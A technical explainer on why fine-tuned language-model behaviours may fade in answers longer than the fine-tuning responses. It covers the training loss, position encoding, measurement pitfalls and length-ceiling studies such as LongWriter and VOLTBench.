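# Why fine-tuned behaviours fade in answers longer than the training responses

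## Background: fine-tuning, token positions and response length

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of one. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of examples or rewards to give it a particular behaviour, such as answering in a fixed format, using a certain tone, refusing dangerous requests or ending with a report on the work done. The base model is the model before that fine-tuning.

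Fine-tuning examples are often short, but users then ask for long answers. A trained behaviour may hold for the first few hundred tokens of such an answer and then weaken, even though the task has not changed. Here, fading means a fall in the rate or strength of a trained behaviour at token positions beyond the length of the fine-tuning examples. Few experiments measure it directly. Much of the evidence comes from related research on where models end their answers, how long they follow an instruction in the prompt, how the effects of safety training are distributed across an answer, and what happens late in long chains of reasoning.

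### Writing one token at a time

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. This is the next-token distribution. The software around the model picks a token from it, appends that token to the text and runs the model again. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, calls the process auto-regressive, because each step takes the earlier output as additional input. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

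$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before position $t$. With a 50-token prompt, the context is nearly all prompt at position 5, but about 99 per cent of it is the model's own output by position 5,000.

An answer ends when the software picks the end-of-sequence token, a special token whose probability the model predicts at every step, as it does for every other token. If this probability were always 0.01, answers would average 100 tokens; at 0.001, they would average 1,000. In real models it is close to zero in mid-sentence and high after a finished answer, and fine-tuning teaches much of that pattern. The pattern is easy to damage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 models, reports that counting such tokens in the loss during one stage of preference training could produce repetitive endings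 or answers that broke off abruptly, so Meta's researchers left them out of the loss at that stage.

### What supervised fine-tuning trains

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as a sum of log-probabilities over the tokens of each answer. With the sign reversed it becomes a loss, which training pushes down:

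$$L = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the model gives the four tokens of a short training answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.25. Their losses are 0.69, 0.22, 0.11 and 1.39, which add up to 2.41. More than half of the total comes from the last token, which has the lowest probability.

The inner sum stops at $|y|$, the length of the answer. If the longest answer in the data has 400 tokens, the loss contains no term for position 401, so its value doesn't depend on whether the trained behaviour persists there. Earlier positions also contribute more terms than later ones, because more answers reach them. If 600 of 1,000 training answers have 100 tokens, 300 have 300 tokens and 100 have 400 tokens, then position 50 contributes 1,000 terms, position 200 contributes 400, position 350 contributes 100 and position 401 contributes none. The length band is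 the range of response lengths covered in training, here 100 to 400 tokens.

Long prompts do not make up for short training responses. Meta's researchers followed common practice and masked the prompt tokens, so only the response tokens entered the loss. A long prompt therefore moves the answer further down the text without adding loss terms for later parts of the answer. For example, a token can be the 38,000th in the text but only the 600th in the answer, and fading concerns its position in the answer.

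Fine-tuning also affects positions beyond the first 400. A Transformer uses the same weights at every position, so an update that makes some token more likely at position 20 also alters the computation at position 2,000. But the loss has no terms for positions past 400, so training never measures the update's effect there.

### Reinforcement learning under a token budget

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed answers with the model's own. The model writes several attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored well and lowers it for the rest. In its simplest form the update for one attempt is

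$$A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad T \le B$$

where $A$ is the attempt's score relative to the average, $\nabla$ marks the direction in which the weights must move to raise the log-probability, $T$ is the number of tokens the model wrote, and $B$ is the token budget, the most it may write. *ContextPilot* (2026), which trains agents to manage their own context, sets the limits at 30,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. Token 2,001 of an output never came into being during that training, so no reward could act on it.

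The sum in reinforcement learning has the same form as in supervised fine-tuning, but the response lengths come from the model's attempts instead of a fixed data set. The attempts may grow or shrink during training, and the range of trained lengths shifts with them, up to the token budget. If nearly every attempt ends by position 5,000, a budget of 32,000 tokens gives little training at position 30,000.

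Many recipes add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The measure is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens $v$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the base model is zero when their predictions are identical. If the fine-tuned model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 where the base model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping the roles of the two models gives 0.51, so the order matters. In *ContextPilot*, the penalty on this divergence has a weight of 0.001, so it only weakly discourages the fine-tuned model from moving away from the base model.

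KL divergence can also be used to measure how far fine-tuning has moved the model's predictions at each position in an answer. When it falls towards zero, the fine-tuned model is predicting much as its base model would. This doesn't necessarily mean that the fine-tuned behaviour has faded. Once an answer contains ten numbered points, for example, the base model may also expect an eleventh, so the two models can agree while the format persists.

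### Attention and distance

To predict the next token, the network must bring information from earlier text to the current position, and attention layers do this. The layer computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for each position it can look at. The match between a query and a key is a score $s$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

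$$a_n = \frac{e^{s_n}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The output is the average of the values, weighted by these weights. Suppose one token, perhaps an instruction in the prompt, has a score of 5 and every other token has a score of 0. The token receives a weight of 0.60 among 100 other tokens, but only 0.13 among 1,000. This decline is called attention dilution. The example holds the scores fixed, but a network can learn to widen the gap between them as the text grows, so longer text tends to reduce the token's weight but doesn't have to.

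The softmax formula does not account for word order. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that mainstream models such as Llama and Qwen add this information through rotary position encoding. The method rotates each query and each key by an angle proportional to its position. Position then affects the score only through the difference between the two angles, which depends on the distance between the tokens. For example, the relative rotation from position 10 back to position 7 is the same as from position 1,010 back to position 1,007.

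The vectors have many dimensions, which rotate in pairs at different speeds. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) gives the rotation of pair $\ell$ as $b^{-2\ell/d}$ radians per token, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $b$ is a constant called the base. With $d = 128$ and $b = 10{,}000$, the fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. The slowest pair turns by 2 degrees over 300 tokens and by 20 degrees over 3,000. At the end of a 3,000-token answer, the slowest pairs are therefore rotated relative to the prompt by angles that never occurred in fine-tuning on 300-token answers with prompts of ordinary size, while the rotations between neighbouring words are the same as in training. A behaviour that depends on the last few words might survive this better than one that depends on attending to the prompt.

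With rotary encoding, a token's distance affects only how much weight attention gives it. *RoVE* (2026) points out that rotary encoding does not change the values, so the content that attention collects from a token is not marked with that token's position.

### Low-rank adapters

Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adapters (LoRA) as a way to fine-tune a model without adjusting every weight. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. Fully training a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix adjusts 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8, the rank used in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), adjusts 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model, and subtracting $BA$ recovers the base model at any time.

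Adapters make the puzzle of long answers easy to state. If $x_t$ is the input to the matrix at position $t$, the output is

$$h_t = W_0 x_t + BA\,x_t$$

and the correction $BA$ is the same at every position. Its effect is not, because that depends on $x_t$. If training happened to tie the correction to some feature that is present early in an answer and absent later, the trained behaviour would fade without any change in the weights. The same holds for full fine-tuning, with a larger matrix in place of $BA$.

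### Context window, pretraining lengths and response lengths

Descriptions of a language model mention three different lengths, and readers can easily assume that a large value for one means a large value for another. In Llama 3, these lengths differ widely.

| Length | What it measures | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The most text, prompt and answer together, that the model supports | 128,000 tokens |
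| Pretraining lengths | The sequences on which the model learnt to predict text | 4,096 and then 8,192 tokens, rising to 128,000 in late stages |
| Fine-tuning response lengths | The answers whose tokens entered the fine-tuning loss | 310 tokens on average |

The context window is about 400 times as long as the average answer in the fine-tuning data. Some answers were longer, but the examples meant for long contexts do little to raise the average. They made up 0.11 per cent of the data, and most of their length was context, with about 37,400 tokens before a response of about 740.

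A model's stated context window can also be longer than the sequences it saw in pretraining. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes how Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, reaches four times its training length in use by combining several adjustments to position encoding and attention. Models also often train on longer sequences only late in pretraining. According to *RLP* (2025), one small Qwen3 model trained on more than 30 trillion tokens at a context of 4,096 before a later stage extended it to 32,000. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Olmo 3, a fully open model family, was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then trained on 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to extend the context to about 65,000.

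Long distances between tokens are scarce within those sequences. A sequence of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of adjacent tokens but only one pair 2,047 tokens apart. An and colleagues found that distances of 1,536 or more made up under 5 per cent of all distances in a widely used pretraining corpus cut to that length. They also trained two small models, with windows of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and tested how long a text could be before the models failed to retrieve numbers hidden in it. Despite their different windows, the models reached the same usable length after similar exposure to the distances involved. The test measured retrieval after pretraining, so it isn't direct evidence about a fine-tuned format or refusal. But it is a reason to ask how often a given length occurred in training, since a specification sheet lists only the maximum.

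Experiments on fine-tuning length need the same care, because the length of an example differs from the length of its answer. In *When Long Helps Short*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one base model, with a context window of 512,000 tokens, on several data sets of short or long examples. They then put a false statement into the prompt, such as a claim that a Chinese city lies in the USA, and asked about the fact. The model trained on short chat data gave the true answer 99.8 per cent of the time, while the model trained on long documents did so half the time, which the researchers take as a sign that it relied too heavily on the prompt. Fine-tuning data can evidently produce very different behaviour from the same base model. But the data sets differed in content as well as length, and the experiment compared lengths of whole examples rather than of answers.

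A base model may thus have read texts of 100,000 tokens while its fine-tuning covered answers of 300. The model has then processed position 3,000 in pretraining, but fine-tuning never trained the behaviour that far into an answer. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that output length follows the lengths in the fine-tuning data, even after pretraining on much longer sequences. It is less clear what decides whether other trained behaviours carry over to positions that fine-tuning never reached. The network applies its fine-tuned weights at every position, so a behaviour could last through an answer of any length, but no term in the loss required it to.

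## What counts as fading, and how to measure it

Fading is a claim about position. To test for it, an experimenter picks a behaviour that a program or a reader can check, divides each answer into passages and scores every passage. A passage may be a sentence, a paragraph, a function in a piece of code or a window of 100 tokens. Let $b_i(t)$ be 1 if the passage at token position $t$ of answer $i$ shows the behaviour, and 0 if it doesn't. For a fixed set $S$ of prompts whose answers all run past position $t$, the rate of the behaviour there is

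$$r(t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} b_i(t)$$

Let $L$ be the length in tokens of the longest training answers. The behaviour fades when, for the same prompts, $r(t)$ is lower at positions beyond $L$ than at positions inside the length band. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on answers of 100 to 400 tokens in which every paragraph ends with a source. On 200 new prompts with long answers, 92 per cent of the paragraphs near position 300 end with a source, but only 61 per cent of those near position 3,000 do, so the behaviour has faded by 31 percentage points.

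The same drop between positions 100 and 350 would not count, because training covered both. It would mean the model had learnt the behaviour badly. A decline that starts inside the band and continues at the same pace beyond it meets the definition, but its shape gives no evidence that the length of the training answers caused it.

Some behaviours need a different denominator. If a model should give a source after each factual claim, the rate should count only passages that contain a claim. A closing report can appear only at the end of an answer, so its rate has to be compared between finished answers of different lengths.

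The rate can also miss weakening that does not yet change the text. If the model's probability for a marker phrase drops from 0.99 to 0.70, software that always picks the most probable token will still print the phrase every time. Recording the probability on each occasion would reveal the drop.

### Problems that resemble fading

A model that stops after 10 of 40 numbered sections has ended early rather than lost the format, since all ten may be perfect. Early endings are common. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOLTBench, a benchmark that tests models on requests for documents of 5 to 500 sections, repeating each request five times. Asked for 100 sections, GPT-4o mini wrote 7 on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 2, about 176 words in all, with almost no variation between runs. Low variation may therefore just mean that a model stops early every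 time.

A trained behaviour can also become less frequent because the whole answer is getting worse. A model that starts repeating itself late in an answer, for example, may drop the behaviour too. LongWriter-8B, which Bai and colleagues fine-tuned for long output, averaged 6,320 words on the 100-section story task, but on the matching code task it produced only 32.6 per cent of the required functions correctly, with much repetition. A falling rate is evidence of fading only if the text around the behaviour is still sound. Falling accuracy in long chains of reasoning needs the same caution, because it may have little to do with any particular trained behaviour.

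Long inputs can also weaken a model's performance, even when the answer stays inside the length band. Varying the prompt length while holding the answer length fixed would separate the effect of prompt length from that of answer length.

An instruction in the prompt can have less effect as the answer gets longer. A trained behaviour doesn't depend on an instruction, so a fine-tuned persona may fade differently from a prompted one. Many deployed models have both the training and the instruction, so a test of whether the trained behaviour fades has to leave the instruction out.

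### When easy answers finish first

Even a flawless scoring program can produce a false decline, because the answers that reach position 2,000 are not a random sample of those that reached position 300. Take 100 answers. Sixty respond to easy prompts, end at 500 tokens and show the behaviour in 90 per cent of their passages. Forty respond to hard prompts, run to 2,000 tokens and show it in a steady 50 per cent. Up to position 500 the pooled rate is

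$$0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 74\%$$

After position 500 only the hard prompts are left, and the pooled rate falls to 50 per cent. No single answer has faded.

Pooling can also hide fading. If the sixty short answers show the behaviour in half of their passages, and the forty long ones drop from 90 to 66 per cent after position 500, the pooled rate is 66 per cent throughout. Following only the forty long answers from start to finish solves the problem in both examples, but the result then describes only hard prompts.

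Reporting how many answers remain at each position at least makes the problem visible. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) does this when comparing base and fine-tuned models. It plots entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, averaged over the answers still running, and prints the number of those answers beneath the curve. The fine-tuned models generally wrote longer answers, so the base and fine-tuned answers still running at a late position could differ in more than the models' training.

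The curve shows a running mean over all tokens up to each position, which would be a poor way to detect fading. If a behaviour holds at 90 per cent for 500 tokens and then drops to 50 per cent, the running mean at position 1,000 is still 70 per cent. Scoring each stretch of text separately would show the drop at once.

The mix of passages can also change within an answer. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule to begin every new or modified function with a fixed comment. Pooled compliance fell as a session went on, then seemed to recover as the agent wrote more page and layout files, where compliance had been high all along. In component files, which hold the reusable parts of a web page, compliance kept falling in two of the three longer tasks, from 66 to 35 to 24 per cent across the early, middle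 and late functions of one task, and from 98 to 66 to 14 per cent in the other.

### Answers cut off by a token limit

Most experiments cap the length of an answer, and the cap distorts the results. Suppose a model ends every answer with a report unless the token limit cuts it off, which happens in 30 of 100 answers. If the experimenter counts those 30 as failures, the success rate is 70 per cent and the missing reports are all in long answers, which looks like fading. If the experimenter discards them, the rate is 100 per cent, but the discarded answers are the ones in which fading was most likely. A better approach is to score the cut answers up to the limit and treat their endings as unknown.

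In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning models come to write "Wait" before reconsidering a step. In one experiment they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with the word. Afterwards the model wrote it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. They then ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent, and "Wait" did not appear in about three million tokens.

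The word may instead have disappeared only because the answers got shorter. Before the reinforcement learning, 48.4 per cent of answers reached the limit of 3,072 tokens and so earned no reward. Training therefore favoured short answers, and the average length fell from 2,466 to 767 tokens.

Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The limit still cut off 23.3 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers, so before training began they chose the word's rate in finished answers as their main outcome. That rate fell from 7.45 per 1,000 tokens to less than 0.01. The share of answers cut off fell only to 18.6 per cent, too small a change to explain the word's disappearance. The word also disappeared in a separate run with 64 training solutions instead of 512, where fewer answers had hit the original limit.

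The longer control rules out truncation as the main cause, but the finding is that one training stage removed a behaviour learned in another, which is different from fading. Fading is a difference between early and late positions in a single model's answers, and after the reinforcement learning this model almost never used the word at any position.

### A test that separates the causes

A sound test needs two fine-tuned copies of the same base model. One learns the behaviour from answers of up to 400 tokens and the other from answers of up to 4,000, on the same topics. Both copies and the unmodified base model then answer the same test prompts, which don't mention the behaviour. The experimenter scores each passage for the behaviour and compares the scores by position in the answer. The base model's scores show how often the behaviour occurs without fine-tuning.

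The copies need comparable amounts of training, but no single design matches them on everything. A thousand answers of 400 tokens contain as much text as a hundred answers of 4,000, but ten times as many prompts. Using equal numbers of answers would instead give the second copy ten times as much text and probably many more instances of the behaviour. The experimenter would therefore have to run both versions and check whether the results agree.

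A model trained on short answers will usually stop before its answer is long enough to test for fading. Evaluators can prevent this by setting the probability of the end-of-sequence token to zero until the answer reaches a chosen length. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) used a related technique, postponing that token in two fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, to check whether longer responses alone could explain why models trained on long examples scored better.

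A model forced to continue after finishing its task may repeat itself or add pleasantries, and those passages are poor material for judging a trained behaviour. Both copies should therefore continue under the same rule. The prompts should also include tasks that need 4,000 tokens, such as describing each of 50 items in a list. The experimenter can shuffle the items so that hard ones don't always come last.

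With invented rates at positions 300 and 3,000, the possible outcomes look like this:

| Trained on short answers | Trained on long answers | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 95% → 60% | 95% → 94% | Fading tied to the length band |
| 95% → 60% | 95% → 61% | A general effect of long text or forced continuation |
| 95% → 60% | 95% → 80% | Both: about 20 of the 35 points go with short training answers |
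| 95% → 94% | 95% → 94% | No fading at this length |

The behaviour should be one that a program can recognise, because a language model's judgements can be unreliable. Kou and colleagues had one language model judge how often sentences revised an earlier step, before and after reinforcement learning. By the model's labels, the rate fell from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent, but by the labels a panel of human annotators gave to a sample of 60 sentences, it rose from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent. Similarly, a judge that makes different errors on early and late passages could make fading appear where there is none, or hide it where it exists.

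Generation settings must also stay fixed. Sampling temperature, for example, controls how strongly the software favours probable tokens. In another of their experiments, a model wrote "wait" about 12.7 times per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6. That difference is far larger than most changes one would hope to detect.

Passages from the same answer are not independent. One hundred answers with 50 passages each give 5,000 scores, but a model that drops the behaviour early in an answer may leave it out of all the later passages. To estimate uncertainty, researchers should therefore resample whole prompts, as Kou and colleagues do, or include a separate term for each run, as McMillan does.

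The choice of score also matters, because a score that accepts only perfect documents falls with length even when the behaviour does not weaken. Suppose each section independently has a 95 per cent chance of following the format, wherever it appears in the document. All sections would then comply in 60 per cent of ten-section documents but in only 0.6 per cent of hundred-section documents.

### Direct tests of trained behaviours

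Little published work appears to test fading directly, even though the obvious experiment would be easy to score. Researchers would fine-tune a model on short answers that use a marker phrase, keep to a format or end with a report, then use a program to score the behaviour in increasingly long answers.

*Hansel* (2024) comes close, and its result points against fading. The method fine-tunes a model to hit a requested output length by adding special tokens to the training examples, which He and colleagues describe as hidden tokens that recur at intervals and track how much length remains. The fine-tuned model still controlled length when the target lay outside the typical range of the fine-tuning data. It missed the target by less than a model with ordinary prompt-based fine-tuning, especially at those unfamiliar lengths.

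So a trained behaviour can carry over to lengths that fine-tuning did not typically cover. But here the recurring tokens add reminders to the text at intervals, and the behaviour is itself about length. A tone of voice or a closing report lacks this support and may not last as well.

A second, weaker piece of evidence from the "Wait" experiments suggests that the word did not become much rarer late in an answer. Before any reinforcement learning, Kou and colleagues ran their fine-tuned model under three token limits and found that the word's frequency in finished answers was stable. A higher limit lets longer answers finish, so a large late drop should have lowered the overall frequency, unless the harder problems behind those answers also led the model to use the word more. However, the comparison averages over whole answers and does not separate positions within the length range of the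 512 training solutions from positions beyond it.

### Prompted constraints in long answers

There is far more evidence on constraints stated in the prompt than on fine-tuned behaviours. It shows how large the declines in long answers can be, and how much of them has causes other than fading. It cannot establish that fine-tuned behaviours fade, because an instruction can weaken for reasons that don't apply to trained weights.

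Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LongWeave*, tested 23 models on seven tasks, including code repair, biographies and sales reports, at target lengths of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Scores fell steeply for some of the best performers:

| Model | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9 | 59.3 | 52.9 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.4 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 35.8 |
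| o3-mini | 62.1 | 56.1 | 43.0 | 30.7 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The design also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because Xiao and colleagues obtained longer answers by supplying more material and more requirements. A longer biography had to include more facts, for example, and a longer sales report had to answer more questions about a larger table. Some scores also drop when an answer misses its target length. A model could therefore score lower on 8,000-token answers even if it is as reliable at token 7,000 as at token 700.

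An analysis of failures by one model, Qwen3-32B, found several kinds. In 14.0 per cent of the classified failures, errors grew worse as the output became longer. In 30.4 per cent, the model carried out the easy parts of a prompt and ignored the harder ones. In another 17.0 per cent, it failed to end its reasoning phase, which left too little room for the answer.

The number of requirements matters even when answers are short. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints at a time, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. She kept the settings of each constraint in the same range throughout, with word counts of 40 to 60 for instance, and checked that prompts with more constraints did not simply contain harder ones. The average chance of meeting any one of $k$ constraints followed

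$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

which gives about 41 per cent at eight constraints. Models met all eight only 5.7 per cent of the time. Constraints on structure suffered about twice as much from each addition as constraints on vocabulary. A benchmark that adds requirements as it adds length will thus record a decline even if position has no effect.

The most dramatic results come from VOLTBench. In one set of tasks, He and colleagues required particular sections to start with a given letter, include a given keyword and follow a given theme. Most models handled tasks with 5 to 50 sections. In the 500-section task, which had 100 constrained sections, no model produced more than 40 correctly, and Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct sections than in the 200-section task.

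This count mixes early endings with broken constraints, because a section that a model never writes cannot be correct. If the constrained sections are spread evenly, a model that stops after 200 flawless sections gets 40 of the 100 constrained sections right. A model that writes all 500 sections but meets only 40 per cent of the constraints gets the same score. Only the second model could be showing something like fading. Early endings were frequent, and some models jumped from the first few sections straight to the last. No model completed the task as requested beyond 50 sections.

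He et al. also recorded models' attention to the constraints in the prompt. In a 40-section diary task, attention normally spiked at the start of each section. In Qwen2.5-3B, the spikes stopped after about 1,500 tokens and the text became repetitive. In Qwen2.5-7B, an unusually large spike near token 750 came just before the model skipped ahead to the final section. The researchers treat these patterns as correlations and name length bias in the training data as another possible contributor.

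The proposed remedy, GLoBo, changes the token probabilities during generation and needs no further training. It blocks the end-of-sequence token until the last section has begun, and it suppresses stock closing phrases such as "I hope these…". When a section reaches its target length, GLoBo waits for a natural break and then raises the probability of the next section's title. If no break comes within about 100 tokens, it raises that probability anyway.

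| 100-section task | LongWriter-8B | Qwen2.5-7B with GLoBo |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of story | 6,320 words | 15,651 words |
| Variation in length between runs | 45.4% of the average | 14.0% of the average |
| Correct code sections | 32.6% | 100% |
| Story quality, scored by a language model | 66.7% | 86.7% |

The abstract reports a 148 per cent gain in length over "the base model", but that figure matches the comparison with LongWriter-8B. Qwen2.5-7B without GLoBo averaged 445 words, so the gain over that model was much larger.

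The results suggest that stopping early caused much of the shortfall. Once the software prevented early endings, a model that normally wrote a few hundred words produced 100 correct sections of code. The results don't show that the format persisted unaided, because GLoBo prompted each new title. An experimenter could test that by blocking the end-of-sequence token and letting the model start each title unprompted.

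McMillan's experiment comes closest to the definition of fading, because it scores the same simple act repeatedly, in order. Across 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a program checked 16,050 functions for the required comment. Without the instruction, the agent wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions. With the instruction, the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6 per cent with each additional function. At that rate, compliance that starts at 80 per cent would fall to about 69 per cent after ten more functions and 56 per cent after twenty.

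The average combines tasks with very different patterns. The odds fell by 16.9 per cent per function when building an analytics dashboard and by 4.5 per cent when reworking a sidebar, but showed no overall trend when setting up a login system. They also fell for a second code base and a second model, Claude Opus 4.6. But McMillan designed the study to vary the size and layout of the configuration files and found the decline while exploring the data. He asks for independent replication before anyone treats the effect as robust.

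Much of the loss came early. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and the agent still included the comment in 55 per cent of the functions after it. This looks more like intermittent omission than a behaviour that holds up to some length and then stops. Because the rule came from a configuration file, there was no range of training-response lengths to compare the decline with. Repeating the experiment without the file, on a model fine-tuned to write the comment in short sessions, would directly test whether the behaviour fades beyond the training length.

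## Why answers stop near the lengths seen in training

Models also learn from fine-tuning when to end an answer, and the evidence on length is clearest for this behaviour. A model fine-tuned on answers of up to 500 words tends to finish near 500 words even when the user asks for 4,000. A length ceiling here means the tendency to end answers near the longest lengths in the fine-tuning data. It determines how often a model's behaviour at later positions can be observed, but it is separate from fading.

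### The LongWriter experiment

Bai and colleagues first tested eight models, four open and four proprietary. They asked each for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire, and no model wrote more than around 2,000. No answer had reached a token limit, so token limits did not explain this. When the request was for more than 10,000 words, the models refused more often, which lowered the average output length.

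To find the cause, the researchers fine-tuned the base model GLM-4-9B separately on three versions of the same 180,000 chat examples. For each version, they set a different length cap and removed every example whose answer exceeded it. They then asked the three models for texts of 500 to 4,000 words.

| Cap on training answers | Share of examples kept | Longest output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
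| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

All three runs started from the same base model, so neither its pretraining nor its context window of 128,000 tokens can explain the differences. Bai and colleagues therefore attribute the differences to the fine-tuning data. They add that many fine-tuning sets contain answers written by other language models, which pass on those models' limits.

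The second and third data sets differ by only about 3,400 answers, 1.9 per cent of the examples, yet the longest output doubled. A small number of long answers can evidently increase the maximum output length substantially. A weakness of the design is that removing long answers also removes the requests for them, so the three models' training data differed in the tasks covered as well as in answer length.

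Adding long answers to the training data does not always make a model write longer ones. In another run, Bai and colleagues added 6,000 texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words from pretraining data and had a model write a matching instruction for each. When asked for 4,000 words or more, the fine-tuned model still produced less than a third of the requested length every time. The researchers attribute this failure to messy web text and to instructions unlike those that users write. Adding 6,000 long answers paired with instructions mostly from real users raised the maximum length to between 10,000 and 20,000 words. The longest answer in a data set therefore only partly predicts how long a model's answers can get, because the model must also learn which requests call for long answers.

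### How a small stopping probability limits length

Let $h_t$ be the probability that the model ends its answer at position $t$, given that it has got that far. An answer runs past position $n$ only if the model continues at every step up to $n$:

$$P(T > n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - h_t)$$

A difference in $h_t$ too small to notice at any one token can make long answers common or rare. With a constant $h_t$ of 0.002, the median answer has about 347 tokens, and fewer than 2 per cent of answers reach 2,000 tokens. With 0.0002, the median is about 3,466 tokens, and 67 per cent reach 2,000.

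A model that stopped only at the ends of 100-token paragraphs, with an 18 per cent chance of stopping at each, would produce roughly the same spread of lengths as one with a constant 0.002 chance of stopping after each token.

The training answers shape these probabilities. Take the 1,000 answers from the earlier example, of which 600 have 100 tokens, 300 have 300 and 100 have 400. If a model knew only its position in the answer, the loss would be lowest when

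$$h_t = \frac{\text{number of answers that end at } t}{\text{number of answers that reach } t}$$

This gives 0.60 at position 100, 0.75 at position 300, 1 at position 400 and zero at every other position up to 400. The value at the longest length is 1 in any data set, because no training answer continues past it.

A real model can also use the text itself, so it could learn to stop when the task is complete rather than at a familiar length. The training data rarely distinguishes these two rules, because a typical answer completes its task at a familiar length. They conflict only when a task needs a longer answer than those in training. The LongWriter results suggest that familiar length then strongly influences where the model stops.

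### Earlier evidence from translation and string editing

Variš and Bojar (2021) had found similar effects in much smaller models. In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, they trained Transformers from scratch on simple string edits, such as copying a string or adding a character to it. The training strings had 11 to 15 characters. Copying was 100 per cent accurate on new strings in that range, 62.6 per cent accurate on shorter strings, and never correct on strings of 16 to 20 characters. The other five edits also scored zero on the longer strings.

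Variš and Bojar then trained English–Czech translation models, each on sentences whose translations fell within one ten-token range. The models generally did best on test sentences of the lengths they had trained on, largely because their translations kept to those lengths even when the source was longer or shorter. A model trained on translations of up to 10 tokens dropped parts of longer sentences but kept the rest fluent. One trained on translations of 51 to 60 tokens repeated phrases when the source was shorter. On the shortest sentences, a model trained on long translations wrote up to ten times as much text as it should have.

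Long sentences are also harder to translate, which could explain part of the failure. To check, the researchers joined short sentence pairs into training examples of 51 to 60 tokens. Models trained on these examples translated real long sentences about as well as a model trained on such sentences, unless the joined pieces had 10 tokens or fewer. Unfamiliar output length was therefore a bigger obstacle than complexity for many long sentences.

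Variš and Bojar also fine-tuned a model, already trained on sentences of all lengths, on a single length range. Its translations deteriorated more for sentences longer than that range than for shorter ones. The original training had covered those longer sentences, so fine-tuning on shorter text had damaged an existing ability. But the test scored whole translations, so it doesn't distinguish translations that ended too early from those with errors in the text.

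Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained small Transformers to copy strings of the letters a and b, swap the two letters, or reverse the string. The training strings were 31 to 40 letters long, and on longer strings nearly every answer was wrong. In copying and swapping, the models mostly stopped too soon, but the letters they had written were correct. In reversal, the letters were wrong too. The first letter of a reversed string is the last letter of the input, which in a longer string is at a position the model never saw in training.

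In a second version of the tasks, filler letters after each result brought the whole answer to 70 letters, so the end of the result was no longer the end of the answer. The models still cut long results short and moved on to the filler. The ceiling can therefore apply to one part of an answer, and it doesn't depend on the end-of-sequence token.

Zavoral and colleagues suggest that the models may have learnt to copy longer strings but stop too early to show it. They propose testing this by blocking the tokens that end a result. The correct letters alone can't show whether this is true, because they all came at output positions covered in training.

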